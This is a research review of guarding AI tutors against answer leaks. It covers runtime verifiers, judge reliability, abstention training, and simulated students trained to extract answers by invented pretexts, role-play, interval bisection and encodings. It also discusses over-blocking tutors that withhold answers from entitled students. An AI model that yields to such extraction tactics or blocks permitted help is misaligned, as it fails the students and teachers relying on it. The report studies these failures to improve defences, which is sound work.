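reply sent = the draft, if it passes every check that applies; otherwise, the fallback for that contract

The first check is ordinary code with access to the reference solution. It looks for the answer, numbers that lead to it, equations, signs of encoded text and decisive operations. In the system's high-assurance mode, a language model called the verifier also reads the draft along with the whole conversation, so it can in principle detect a solution the tutor has revealed piece by piece. If the verifier returns an error, the student gets the fallback.

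### What the rule guarantees

Unlike training, this function guarantees that no draft reaches a student without passing the checks, as long as every reply goes through it and nobody tampers with the software around it. The guarantee holds no matter how persuasive the student is or which model wrote the draft.

The software handled permissions just as reliably. In 100 test cases, it accepted all 60 requests that a trusted record supported and rejected the other 40, in which students merely claimed to have permission or had a record that did not cover the request. The rule can also correct a tutor that withholds too much. When A4 allowed a full answer, the model gave it directly in only 14 of 20 drafts, and the fallback supplied it in the other six.

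But the guarantee does not ensure that the checks recognise every leak. If a draft gives the answer away in words that neither check recognises, the function sends it. If the reference solution is incorrect, the code will also look for the wrong numbers. Only testing can show how often the checks fail in these ways.

### Replacing nearly every draft

Kadir had Gemini 3.5 reply to 599 tutoring prompts, then applied different checks to the same drafts, so any difference came from the checks. Three Gemini models judged whether each reply leaked and rated its helpfulness from 1 to 2, without knowing which version they were reading. The table also includes two tutors that did not use these drafts.

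| Tutor | Drafts replaced | Leaks according to most judges | Leaks according to at least one judge | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5, no check | 0 | 181 | 392 | 1.918 |
| Gemini 3.5, hybrid check | 505 | 14 | 248 | 1.383 |
| Gemini 3.5, strict check | 581 | 0 | 237 | 1.298 |
| Contract A1 every time, no language model | none | 0 | 54 | 1.370 |
| Gemini 2.5, prompt alone | 0 | 19 | 143 | 1.897 |

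The strict check removed every leak that a majority of the judges saw. It also replaced 97% of the drafts, and helpfulness fell from near the top of the scale to less than a third of the way up. The strict check replaced 400 of the 418 original drafts in which most judges saw no leak. Some of those 400 may have contained leaks that the judges missed. If none did, the over-blocking rate was about 96%.

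The hybrid check, which adds the verifier to the code check, was only slightly less drastic. Nearly all of its effect came from the code check, which by itself replaced 503 drafts and cut the number of leaks, as decided by a majority of the judges, to 11. The verifier read the remaining 96 drafts and blocked two more, but the judges then counted 14 leaks. Only two replies had changed, so the judges must have given at least one identical reply a different verdict the second time.

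The code check replaced 503 of the 599 drafts and cut the number of leaks from 181 to 11. If the fallbacks never leak, replacing 503 drafts at random would have left about 29. The check therefore did better than chance, but most of the reduction came from the number of drafts it replaced.

The fourth tutor in the table used contract A1 for every prompt, and ordinary code produced its replies. It also had no replies that a majority of judges called leaks. It was slightly more helpful than the tutor with the strict check, and individual judges flagged it far less often. On these measures, a developer willing to accept the strict check's drawbacks would therefore have done better without a language model.

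Gemini 2.5, restrained only by a prompt, leaked in 19 replies and was almost as helpful as the unchecked Gemini 3.5. Kadir used it as a stand-in for LearnLM, but both the model and the prompt changed, so the test doesn't show that LearnLM's training made the difference. Changing both did avoid about nine in ten of the 181 leaks with almost no loss of helpfulness, and no version of the check came close to that.

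### A test with new problems and attacks

For a later test, Kadir fixed the problems, attacks, judges and analysis in advance and had the plan independently timestamped. The test had 480 conversations about 40 new problems, with 12 ways of trying to get the answer. According to most judges, the tutor's drafts leaked in 42 conversations (8.8%), while the replies that students would have received after both checks leaked in eight (1.7%). In seven of those eight, the draft had also leaked. In the other, the leak appeared only after a fallback replaced the draft. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 2.3 to 13.1 percentage points.

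Helpfulness fell by 0.192, much less than in the first test. The system sent a fallback on 42% of turns, compared with at least 84% of replies in that test, so more of the model's own teaching reached the student.

Half of the remaining leaks came from an attack called interval bisection, in which the student asks questions such as "is it more than 50?" Each honest reply can halve the range that contains the answer without stating the answer. Six of the eight leaks concerned the same problem, so a different set of problems could easily have produced a noticeably higher or lower leak rate.

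The verifier was much more active this time, making 219 of the 336 blocks. But Kadir didn't run a version with only the code check, so it is unclear how many leaks the verifier prevented. The verifier also used the same model as one of the judges, which could make the system look better than it is. However, all three judges separately counted fewer leaks after the checks.

Kadir abandoned a first attempt at this test because all 38 calls to the verifier returned errors. In a classroom, the same fault would have replaced every draft that reached the verifier with a fallback until somebody fixed it. Any system that blocks unchecked drafts will over-block like this whenever a check breaks down.

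### Leaks the rules had not seen

Kadir developed the code check on 200 invented replies, some of which leaked. The first version did worse than chance, catching 40% of the leaks and wrongly flagging 80% of the acceptable replies. Kadir then revised the rules to fit these replies, and the check classified all of them correctly. It caught none of the leaks in a fresh set of 200 replies, where the leaks used encodings.

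Similarly, in an earlier run of 240 live conversations, the code check intervened 99 times but stopped none of the 12 leaks that most judges saw. Its rules matched surface features that had little to do with whether a reply leaked.

The verifier did better on the fresh set, catching 83 of the 100 leaks and passing 96% of the acceptable replies. It can recognise paraphrases that no rule covers. Kadir also wrote the test cases, so students might find gaps that the cases miss.

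*Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier that checks a draft against many rules written in plain language. With 4 billion parameters, it checked 1,000 rules against about 4,000 tokens of text in 1.8 seconds on one graphics processor. Accuracy is a bigger obstacle than speed. After training on rules from three sets of regulations, the verifier was right 88.8% of the time on new cases under those rules and 77.7% on healthcare and payment rules it had not seen. On real insurance calls, the trained verifiers approved 19–26% of violations, usually with high confidence, so sending only low-confidence cases to a stronger model would catch few of these errors. Pitis and colleagues recommend using such a verifier to monitor systems and refer cases for further review, but not as the only means of enforcement.

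Models trained to recognise or refuse harmful requests also do worse on unfamiliar inputs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested Qwen3Guard-8B, a model trained to detect unsafe text. Its accuracy was 91.0% on prompts from public collections but 33.8% on 145 new prompts that put harmful requests in a professional-sounding context. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found that models that refuse a request in chat do not always refuse it when they control a robot.

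The drop is sometimes smaller. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a small trained guard that still recognised most unsafe prompts on topics left out of its training. Its accuracy dropped notably only on copyright violations, to 62.2%.

Unfamiliar inputs can get past a runtime check as well as a trained model, but some of the check's failures are easier to repair. If a code check misses a leak, a developer can add a rule, rerun the old cases and know that the new rule will catch that pattern every time. Retraining a model on the same leak may also help with related ones, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will stop any of them, including the original.

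### Why meaning is hard to filter

Several theoretical results help explain why the checks on form work much more reliably than the checks on meaning. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider a model that could produce any string of text and a policy that forbids some of those strings. A perfect check blocks every forbidden string and passes all the others. They prove that such a check exists only if an algorithm can decide, for every string, whether the policy forbids it, because a perfect check would itself be that algorithm.

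An algorithm can decide whether a reply contains a banned phrase. But Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its text produces a given behaviour. Under the theorem's assumptions, a programming tutor therefore cannot have a check that blocks exactly the programs that behave like the solution. A check that blocks all of them must also block infinitely many harmless programs.

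Practical checks could still perform well despite this theorem. Real replies have a maximum length, so a perfect check exists in principle, even though no general method can construct one. The theorem also concerns the number of possible strings, not how often they occur, so a check could make infinitely many mistakes that hardly ever come up. For the same reason, the theorem cannot explain why Kadir's verifier missed 17 leaks rather than more or fewer.

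An argument in *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) also applies to short replies. The student can ask the tutor to shift every letter of its reply three places along the alphabet and then reverse the shift, so the coded reply gives away as much as the original. Pisan's detector looks for a few known encodings, but a student can invent another. If any code is possible and the check doesn't know which one the student chose, any string could be a coded solution, so the check must block everything or nothing. The argument assumes that the model can apply whatever code it is given, which real models do imperfectly.

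A runtime check can also miss harmful replies because its computing time is limited. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some models can produce harmful replies that no efficient filter can tell from safe ones. The models in the proofs are deliberately contrived, and a tutor's check has an advantage over a general safety filter because it is given the answer it has to protect.

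That advantage is smaller when the student combines several replies. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proves that limiting what users can infer from a series of permitted replies also limits how useful the replies are to honest users, because the same facts often serve honest and dishonest users alike. The conflict is particularly sharp in tutoring, where a hint is useful because it brings the student closer to the answer.

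### How many leaks do the judges miss?

A model that judges leaks for an experiment has to recognise meaning, just as a verifier does. Kadir tested the panel of three Gemini judges against three human raters on 240 replies, half original drafts and half the versions the system released. The raters reached a clear majority on 236 replies and judged 48 of them to be leaks. The panel's majority flagged only five of these leaks (10.4%). It correctly passed 98.9% of the acceptable replies.

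The human raters still found that the checks helped. They counted leaks in 32 of 117 drafts (27%) and 16 of 119 released replies (13%). The leak rate fell by about half, whereas the panel had counted a fall of four-fifths in the timestamped test. All three raters also scored the released replies 0.5 to 0.75 points lower for helpfulness on a five-point scale.

The human raters are not a perfect standard either, since they often disagreed about whether the same reply gave too much away. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. For pairs of Kadir's raters, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.63.

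Individual Gemini judges also disagreed. In the timestamped test, one flagged 275 of the 480 original conversations, another 41 and the third 16. With the strict check in the first test, 237 replies were flagged by at least one judge, and at least 219 of those were fallbacks. Either the fallbacks leak surprisingly often or one judge was far too sensitive. The majority vote hides any such oversensitivity but makes the panel miss more leaks.

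Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting the measured rate for both kinds of error. Applied to leaks, the formula is

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

where sensitivity is the share of leaks that the judge flags and specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it passes. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of acceptable replies, for example, a tutor that never leaks will appear to leak 5% of the time. If the judge misses leaks, a poor tutor will look better than it is.

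The correction fails for Kadir's panel. With a sensitivity of 0.104 and a specificity of 0.989, the denominator is only 0.093. In the timestamped test, the correction raises the panel's 8.8% for the original drafts to about 82%, and its 1.7% for the released replies to about 6%. Neither is close to what the human raters counted. For the unchecked drafts in the first test, the formula gives more than 300%, which is impossible. So the panel must have caught a much larger share of the leaks in that test than in the replies that the humans rated.

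Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains why such corrections go wrong. Dividing by 0.093 multiplies any error in the measured rate by almost 11. A judge's accuracy can also depend on which model wrote the replies. In one of Fiedler's tests on biology questions, the divisor was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Using one model's correction for both could reverse which model appeared better.

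The same applies to comparisons between tutors, including those for TutorRL and EDUARDO, which also relied on model judges. If training or a runtime check removes blunt leaks but leaves disguised ones, a judge that recognises only blunt ones will report a large improvement. A measured leakage rate close to zero is good evidence that the judge raised few false alarms, but we can infer little from it about how many leaks the judge missed. Kadir's 10.4% cannot be used to correct these figures, because the judges and definitions were different.

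Judges do better when the question is narrow. *SocraticRepair* (2026), which describes a tutor for debugging programs, reports a kappa of 0.83 between its judge and one computing student on whether 40 replies had disclosed too much too early. In *MisconceptDialogue*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) found kappas as high as 0.91 between model judges and people on whether a simulated student had solved a follow-up problem. But the students' success rate depended heavily on the scoring rule. For the same conversations, it was 42.1% when the rule required an exact match with the expected answer and 81.3% when a model judged their reasoning.

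Zhao and colleagues also define a leak narrowly in their tests with students who press for the answer, counting only replies that reveal the final answer. Software first looks for the answer's digits, and a model then judges whether each match is a real leak. On 30 examples, the judge's agreement with two people averaged a kappa of 0.81. One of their tutors uses the same judge at runtime to decide which drafts to rewrite, so a leak that the judge consistently misses is neither rewritten nor counted.

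## Which approach holds when students press for the answer?

Most of the results for trained tutors come from simulated students who cooperate. The closest thing to a direct comparison under pressure is by Zhao, Knežević and Käser, who tested several tutors against simulated students trying to get the answer. TutorRL gave the answer away as often as its untrained base model. A runtime check worked very well on a large model and poorly on a small one. Against the most persistent student, an instruction to reason before replying worked at least as well as the runtime check.

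### A student trained to extract answers

The test used 240 grade-school word problems. Each tutor's prompt contained the problem, the correct answer, an instruction never to reveal it, and a warning that the student would try many tricks. A conversation ended early if either side stated the final answer. The leakage rates are shares of conversations, averaged over three runs, and a conversation counted as a leak only if a tutor's reply gave the final answer.

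Zhao and colleagues used six kinds of pressure. Three were blunt: demanding the answer, expressing distress, and offering a wrong answer in the hope of a correction. The other three were persuasive: inventing circumstances to justify revealing the answer, building rapport, and rewording the request to sound reasonable. With prewritten messages, invented circumstances worked best, drawing out the answer in 74% of conversations on average. Emotional pressure worked least well, at 47%. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 revealed the answer only 6% of the time in response to blunt demands, but 71% of the time in response to invented circumstances.

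Messages written in advance can't respond to what the tutor says, so the researchers also prompted a language model to play a student who presses for the answer. The model kept slipping out of this role and solving the problem by following the tutor's hints. In conversations with the 32-billion-parameter tutor, the simulated student reached the answer itself 75% of the time, and the tutor leaked it only 4% of the time. The low leak rate is weak evidence that the tutor is robust, because most of the conversations ended before it had faced much pressure.

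The researchers then trained a student model with 7 billion parameters on simulated conversations that mixed all six kinds of pressure. The trained student solved the problem in 3% of its conversations with the same tutor, and the tutor now leaked the answer in 70%. A version trained only on blunt pressure got the answer in 24% of conversations, and one trained only on persuasion got it in 74%.

### Trained tutors under pressure

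The first three tutors in the table had training in how to teach. The others had only the prompt.

| Tutor | Leaks with the prompted student | Leaks with the trained student | Average turn of the leak (trained student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TutorRL (7 billion parameters) | 17% | 83% | 8.7 |
| Fine-tuned on *MathDial* | 40% | 70% | 6.1 |
| SocraticLM | 34% | 70% | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TutorRL's base | 14% | 82% | 6.3 |
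| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 34% | 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4% | 70% | 10.8 |

TutorRL was trained with a penalty for giving the answer away, but this made almost no difference to how often it did so. Under the other forms of pressure that Zhao and colleagues tried, its results ranged from four points better to five points worse than its base model's.

TutorRL's leaks did come later than its base model's, by 1.4 to 2.6 turns on average in every comparison. A student who gives up after five or six messages would therefore probably get the answer less often from TutorRL, while one who keeps going gets it just as often. This is consistent with the formula for the optimum of preference training, in which a reward changes the odds of giving the answer by a fixed factor and a persuasive student can raise them again.

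With the trained student, the supervised tutors leaked answers less often than Qwen2.5 7B. With the prompted student, they leaked more than twice as often as Qwen2.5 7B, partly because that student solved fewer problems with their help and so had more time to press for the answer. SocraticLM leaked under little pressure with either student. With the trained student, its leaks came after fewer than three turns on average.

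The choice of model mattered more than any of this training. Under the strongest pressure, Llama 3.1 8B, with no training as a tutor, leaked less than half as often as the trained tutors. Greater size alone didn't help, since the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 leaked in 80% of conversations. GPT-5, with only a prompt, leaked in 4.6%, or about 11 of 240. But its hints sometimes gave away too much. In one conversation it narrowed the answer to a range of whole numbers such as 9 to 11, which the researchers did not count as a leak.

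### Checking the reply or reasoning first

Zhao and colleagues tested two defences on the tutors that had no training in teaching. In the runtime defence, a 70-billion-parameter judge checks each draft, and a model rewrites any draft that leaks the answer. For the other defence, they prompted the tutor to write a plan for guiding the student without revealing the answer, and then to write the reply. The student receives only the reply.

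| Tutor model | Prompt alone | Judge and rewriter | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82% | 61% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 6% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70% | 4% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80% | 8% | 8% |

These are the shares of conversations in which each tutor leaked the answer to the trained student. Both defences nearly eliminated leaks from the 32-billion-parameter model, but the smallest model still leaked often with either one.

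The 61% figure makes runtime enforcement look less effective than it can be. The same judge checked the drafts and counted the leaks, so nearly all the leaks in that column must come from rewrites that still contained the answer. The system sent those rewrites to the student without checking them again. A second check with a safe fallback, as in Kadir's release rule, would have brought the measured leak rate close to zero, though the true rate might have been higher.

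Reasoning first matched or beat the judge and rewriter on every model in the table, even though it needs no outside judge. Under weaker pressure, the judge and rewriter sometimes did better. Against one of the prompted students, for example, the 32-billion-parameter tutor leaked the answer in 5% of conversations with reasoning first and in almost none with the judge and rewriter.

These results suggest that a model can withhold answers under pressure without outside enforcement. A longer prompt alone cut one model's leak rate from 70% to 3%. But every tutor that reasoned first still leaked in some conversations, so an outside check may still be the only way to guarantee that a reply obeys a rule.

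Reasoning doesn't always make a model more discreet. *Loose Lips* (2026) tested whether AI agents disclosed users' private information in conversations, and found that reasoning models leaked more than comparable models without reasoning. Models also leaked more when they put finishing the task first. The results may differ because the tutors' prompt told them to reason about how to withhold the answer, while an agent may spend its reasoning on getting the task done.

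The defences were also less consistent outside mathematics. On multiple-choice questions in law, philosophy, economics and health, the trained student got the answer from Qwen2.5 7B in 88% of conversations. The judge and rewriter reduced this to 61%, and reasoning first reduced it to 10%. On programming problems the model also leaked in 88% of conversations, but reasoning first only reduced this to 41%. The researchers checked for programming leaks by running the tutor's code against each problem's official tests, rather than relying on a language model's judgement. Tutors often began with proper guidance, then gave pseudocode and code fragments, and finally combined them into a working program.

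### When the student may have the answer

In these conversations the answer was always off limits, so a tutor that declined everything would have scored perfectly. *SHAPE*, the benchmark for tutors that take account of what a student has mastered, also includes students who should get the answer because they have mastered every concept the question requires. The required concepts are those the question uses directly, plus all those that come before them on a map of 211 linear algebra concepts. Finding the projection of one vector onto another, for example, requires dot products, vector lengths and projections. The tutor can give the answer to a student who knows all three, but should ask one who knows only the first two a question about projections.

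The benchmark contains 9,087 student-question pairs, and the researchers tested a random 200. Each test was a single message. The tutor's prompt listed what the student had and had not mastered, so the model did not have to guess this. In the versions with pressure, the message contained either an instruction not to refuse or a new role for the model in which only answers mattered.

The table gives the share of replies that leaked the solution to a student who had not mastered everything required. The pressure columns use whichever message worked better. The last column adds the gating pipeline, which uses a script to choose between answering and teaching.

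| Model | No pressure | Pressure | Pressure, with gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9% | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6% | 76% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1% | 96% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 94% | 61% |
| Qwen3-80B | 1% | 100% | 8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37% | 98% | 93% |
| EduChat-32B (fine-tuned tutor) | 11% | 94% | not tested |
| EduChat-8B (fine-tuned tutor) | 78% | 87% | not tested |
| SocraticLM (fine-tuned tutor) | 95% | 98% | not tested |

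Without gating, Qwen3-80B didn't apply the rule, whether or not students pressed for the answer. When they didn't press, it leaked the answer in only 1% of cases, but it also withheld it from 99% of the students who were entitled to it. When they pressed, it answered almost everybody. With gating, it gave the answer to every entitled student, with or without pressure, and leaked it in under 10% of the other cases.

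Fine-tuning gave little protection here either. EduChat-32B, a tutor fine-tuned from Qwen3, withheld answers much more reliably than Qwen3-32B when students didn't press, but under pressure it gave in almost as often as Qwen3-32B did. EduChat-8B resisted one of the messages somewhat better than the 8-billion-parameter model without the fine-tuning. Most replies in which it withheld the answer were in Chinese, while those that gave the answer were in English, and the researchers suspect that it was repeating patterns from mainly Chinese training data. SocraticLM gave nearly everyone the answer without being pressed.

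The gate also made mistakes. Even without pressure, the stronger models leaked in about 6% to 11% of cases with gating. A language model first has to work out which concepts a question requires, and if it misses the one that the student lacks, the script allows the answer. Such errors probably explain many of the remaining leaks. That model also reads the student's message, so the gate is less well protected from manipulation than Pisan's policy core. However, the gate adds few tokens, since one exchange used about 1,135 with the pipeline and 943 without.

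The results also depend heavily on which kinds of pressure the researchers chose. In a further test, restrictions on the form of the reply made Claude Opus 4.5 leak the answer 94% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked it only 10% of the time. With the role-playing message, Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked more often than Claude Opus 4.5. False claims to have mastered the material were much less effective than role play, perhaps because the prompt contained a record that contradicted them. The gating pipeline reduced Claude Opus 4.5's leak rate under the reply restrictions from 94% to 6%.

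A single-message test may also be too easy. *SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) compared single questions with conversations of five to eight turns in which the student's requests gradually escalated. When students wanted the tutor to do their thinking or assignments for them, GPT-5-mini's rate of harmful replies rose from 16% to 76% in physics and from 50% to 90% in mathematics. The short and long tests used different material, so length may not explain the whole increase.

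### Getting the answer in instalments

A persistent student can also start a new conversation. Muttineni and colleagues tested this on 60 four-step word problems with two small tutors, both prompted not to reveal answers. When the scripted student invented a reason for needing the answer, the tutors revealed it in 67% and 75% of attempts. A simple check for the final answer cut both rates to zero, as expected, since the test also counted leaks by looking for the final answer.

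The check did not help when a student asked for a complete solution to a "practice" problem that was really the assigned one with new numbers. The tutors gave away the method in 58% and 100% of attempts, with or without the check. A stricter check that tracked the whole conversation made no difference, because none of the assigned problem's values appeared in the reply.

The researchers' remedy is a ledger for each student that carries over from one conversation to the next. Software turns the solution to each problem into a graph of steps, and the ledger records the values and methods the tutor has revealed. Before releasing a reply, the software works out which steps the student could do after reading it. A step counts if the student has seen its value, or has seen the method and can already get all the values it needs. The software blocks the reply if these steps include the final answer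 or more than half of the steps the student has not yet done alone.

In one problem, a bus travels at 54 km per hour for 3 hours and then at 41 km per hour for 2 hours, and the fare is 7 cents per km. The student has to multiply twice to get the distances, add them, and multiply by the fare. A worked solution for a different bus shows multiplication and addition in the same arrangement. The student could derive all four steps from it, so the ledger blocks that solution.

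This reduced leaks through practice problems to 8% and 18%, and scripted honest students still finished 98% of their problems. Most remaining leaks happened because the software did not recognise that two problems had the same structure. For students who asked for one step per session, the ledger did no better than the check on a single conversation.

Some of these replies arguably should not count as leaks. Worked examples are a common way to teach, and Pisan's help ladder allows them at H5. A teacher who wants students to learn the method from an example would consider the ledger's success over-blocking.

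### What the comparisons leave open

None of these tests compares good training with good enforcement. The tutors trained to teach that Zhao and colleagues and *SHAPE* tested had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and most were at the bottom of that range. TutorRL was also at a disadvantage because the test prompt contained the answer and its training prompt did not, so it was more likely to have a correct answer to give away. Neither study ran its trained tutors with a runtime check or a gate, so it is unknown whether a trained model would leave fewer bad drafts for the check to catch.

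TutorRL's training also included no student who pressed for the answer. The closest attempt at such training, *CoDAE* (Yuan, LaCroix and colleagues, 2025), used supervised fine-tuning on rewritten homework conversations to train four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One version of the training data also included emotional threats from students, paired with suitable replies written by hand. Adding these examples changed the share of replies that gave the answer by at most two percentage points for any model.

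With a version that also added students who kept saying they didn't know, Gemma 2 gave the answer in 6% of replies, down from 10% before any training, but Llama 3.1 gave it in 51%, up from 19%. Not all the test questions were attempts to extract an answer, so these figures measure resistance to pressure only indirectly.

Reinforcement learning might do better, since the tutor would learn from how the student responds to its replies. A developer could use Zhao and colleagues' trained student in TutorRL's training. But if a student ignores hints, the tutor gets very little reward for hinting, while giving the answer still raises the student's score, so the penalty for a leak would have to be larger than with a cooperative student. Training against one adversary could also teach the tutor to resist only that adversary's habits.

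The age of the models also limits these comparisons. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, among the strongest tested, date from 2025, and newer models may resist pressure better. Macina and colleagues found that newer Gemini models leaked little, but with a student who wasn't pressing for the answer. Kadir's attacks provide some evidence for a runtime check. In conversations where the attacker adapted over several turns, the release check cut leaks from 20 of 160 to 6.

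Adak and colleagues warn that simulated attackers may not behave like ordinary learners. The PeteChat conversations showed that real students do test a tutor's limits, but *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) notes that few studies follow students' conversations with AI tutors over time. The practical value of TutorRL's extra two turns depends on how long students usually keep pressing.

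## Does training work better when the model withholds because it is unsure?

Training has worked better at getting models to withhold answers they are unsure of than at getting tutors to withhold answers under pressure. A penalty for wrong answers can teach a model to abstain mainly on questions it would have got wrong, and in some experiments the same training also improved its answers. But software outside the model can do about as well by estimating how likely each answer is to be right and hiding the doubtful ones. A developer can also change how strict that software is at any time.

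A tutor's software can look up the facts that determine whether to withhold an answer, such as what the student has mastered or whether a teacher has released the solution. But no record lists the questions a model will get wrong, so any method for deciding when to abstain has to estimate the likelihood of an error from the model itself.

Training a model to withhold answers when it is unsure is easier in some ways than training it to withhold answers it knows. Developers can usually check an answer against a reference, whereas judges often disagree about how much a hint reveals. A user who wants the truth also has little reason to press for a guess.

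### Why guessing pays

Training on questions with checkable answers often gives a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. "I don't know" then scores 0, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, so this scoring favours guessing every time. Preference training also encourages models to answer.

*TruthRL* (2025) explains how scoring affects abstention in GRPO, which trains a model by comparing several replies to the same question. Suppose there are two replies, one that abstains and one that is wrong. If both get the same score, neither is better than average, so training does not favor either. With +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, the abstention scores above the average and becomes more likely, but if the other reply is correct, it scores below the average and becomes less likely.

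Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, let the penalty vary. A wrong answer earns −λ, where λ now measures the cost of an error and not, as in TutorRL, the cost of a leak. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − λ(1 − p)

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ at 3, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. At 80%, answering earns 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2, while at 70% it earns 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2. The threshold is 50% when λ is 1 and about 91% when λ is 10. The reward encourages the model to follow this rule but doesn't ensure that it can tell an 80% chance from a 70% one.

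### Stating the penalty in a prompt

Mohamadi and colleagues tested whether explaining the scoring in the prompt would produce the same behaviour in 11 leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1. They told each model that it could answer "I don't know", that a wrong answer would lose it 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and that it should maximise its expected score.

On 1,273 medical exam questions, none of the models abstained, although they got 6% to 36% wrong. With a penalty of 100 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. On graduate-level science questions, some models did abstain more when the penalty was higher. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% with no stated penalty to 21% at the highest one. On one school mathematics problem, DeepSeek-V3 identified the question as ambiguous and drafted "I don't know" as the safest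 reply, but then gave a wrong number.

Newer models may handle such instructions better. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites later work in which telling a model to abstain changed its behaviour more than changing the size of the penalty did. A prompt can therefore make a model more cautious without making it follow a particular threshold.

### What the penalty teaches

Mohamadi and colleagues use the name Reinforced Hesitation for training with the variable penalty. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B at each penalty on hard competition mathematics, then tested each copy on 2,538 problems. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers, and selective accuracy, in the last column, is the share of those answers that are correct.

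| Penalty λ | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

Training with a penalty of 1 removed nearly half of the wrong answers and lowered the share of right ones by less than one percentage point. The model tended to abstain on problems it was likely to get wrong. On the 154 problems it mostly declined to answer, the model trained without a penalty was right only 34% of the time.

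Further caution lost many correct answers. With λ at 10, the model mostly abstained on 878 problems, and the model without a penalty was right on 75% of them. A user who wanted as many correct answers as possible would call that over-blocking, but abstaining on these problems earns more reward on average because a 75% chance of being right is well below the 91% threshold.

A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, showed a similar pattern on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, it got about 15% wrong. A penalty of 1 cut this to 3% or less, and the model abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones.

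Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, fixed the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and varied the reward for abstaining. This also sets a threshold for answering, at a probability of being correct of (1 + reward)/2. They trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
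|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

The top row matches the formula's prediction, since a blind guess among four options is already right 25% of the time. Qwen became much more reliable as the reward rose, and at 0.3 about 82% of its answers were right. Granite stopped answering altogether. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Granite's change from 7% to 78% is too large to be chance.

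### Questions that cannot be answered

A model can also be right to withhold because the question lacks necessary information. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, give the example of a problem that defines x and then asks for x² + y without defining y. They trained Qwen2.5 3B to say "I don't know" to such questions and explain what was missing. For these questions, the reward was 0.3 for withholding plus 0.7 for a correct explanation. For answerable questions, it was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know".

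The trained model withheld an answer on 68% of the unanswerable questions, up from 9%, and correctly identified the problem on 55%, up from less than 1%. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, withheld an answer on 52% and correctly identified the problem on 47%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 49% to 57%, though the trained model still answered "I don't know" to 20% of them. Without the −1 penalty, that share was 36%.

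This reward teaches a model to recognise whether a question can be answered, not to act on its own doubts, because a wrong guess on an answerable question scores better than "I don't know". A good prompt can also produce much of this ability. With five worked examples in its prompt, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 withheld answers to 66% of unanswerable questions and only 15% of answerable ones.

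### A selector outside the model

A developer can leave the answering model unchanged and add a selector that estimates the probability that each draft answer is right. If the estimate is below a threshold, the system replies "I don't know" instead of showing the draft. This is runtime enforcement based on a learned estimate rather than a mastery record.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared selectors with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B. The model answered trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset without access to search. A correct answer earned 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and an abstention 0, where τ is the confidence threshold. This is the same three-way reward on a different scale. At a threshold of 85%, a correct answer earned 0.15 and a wrong one lost 0.85.

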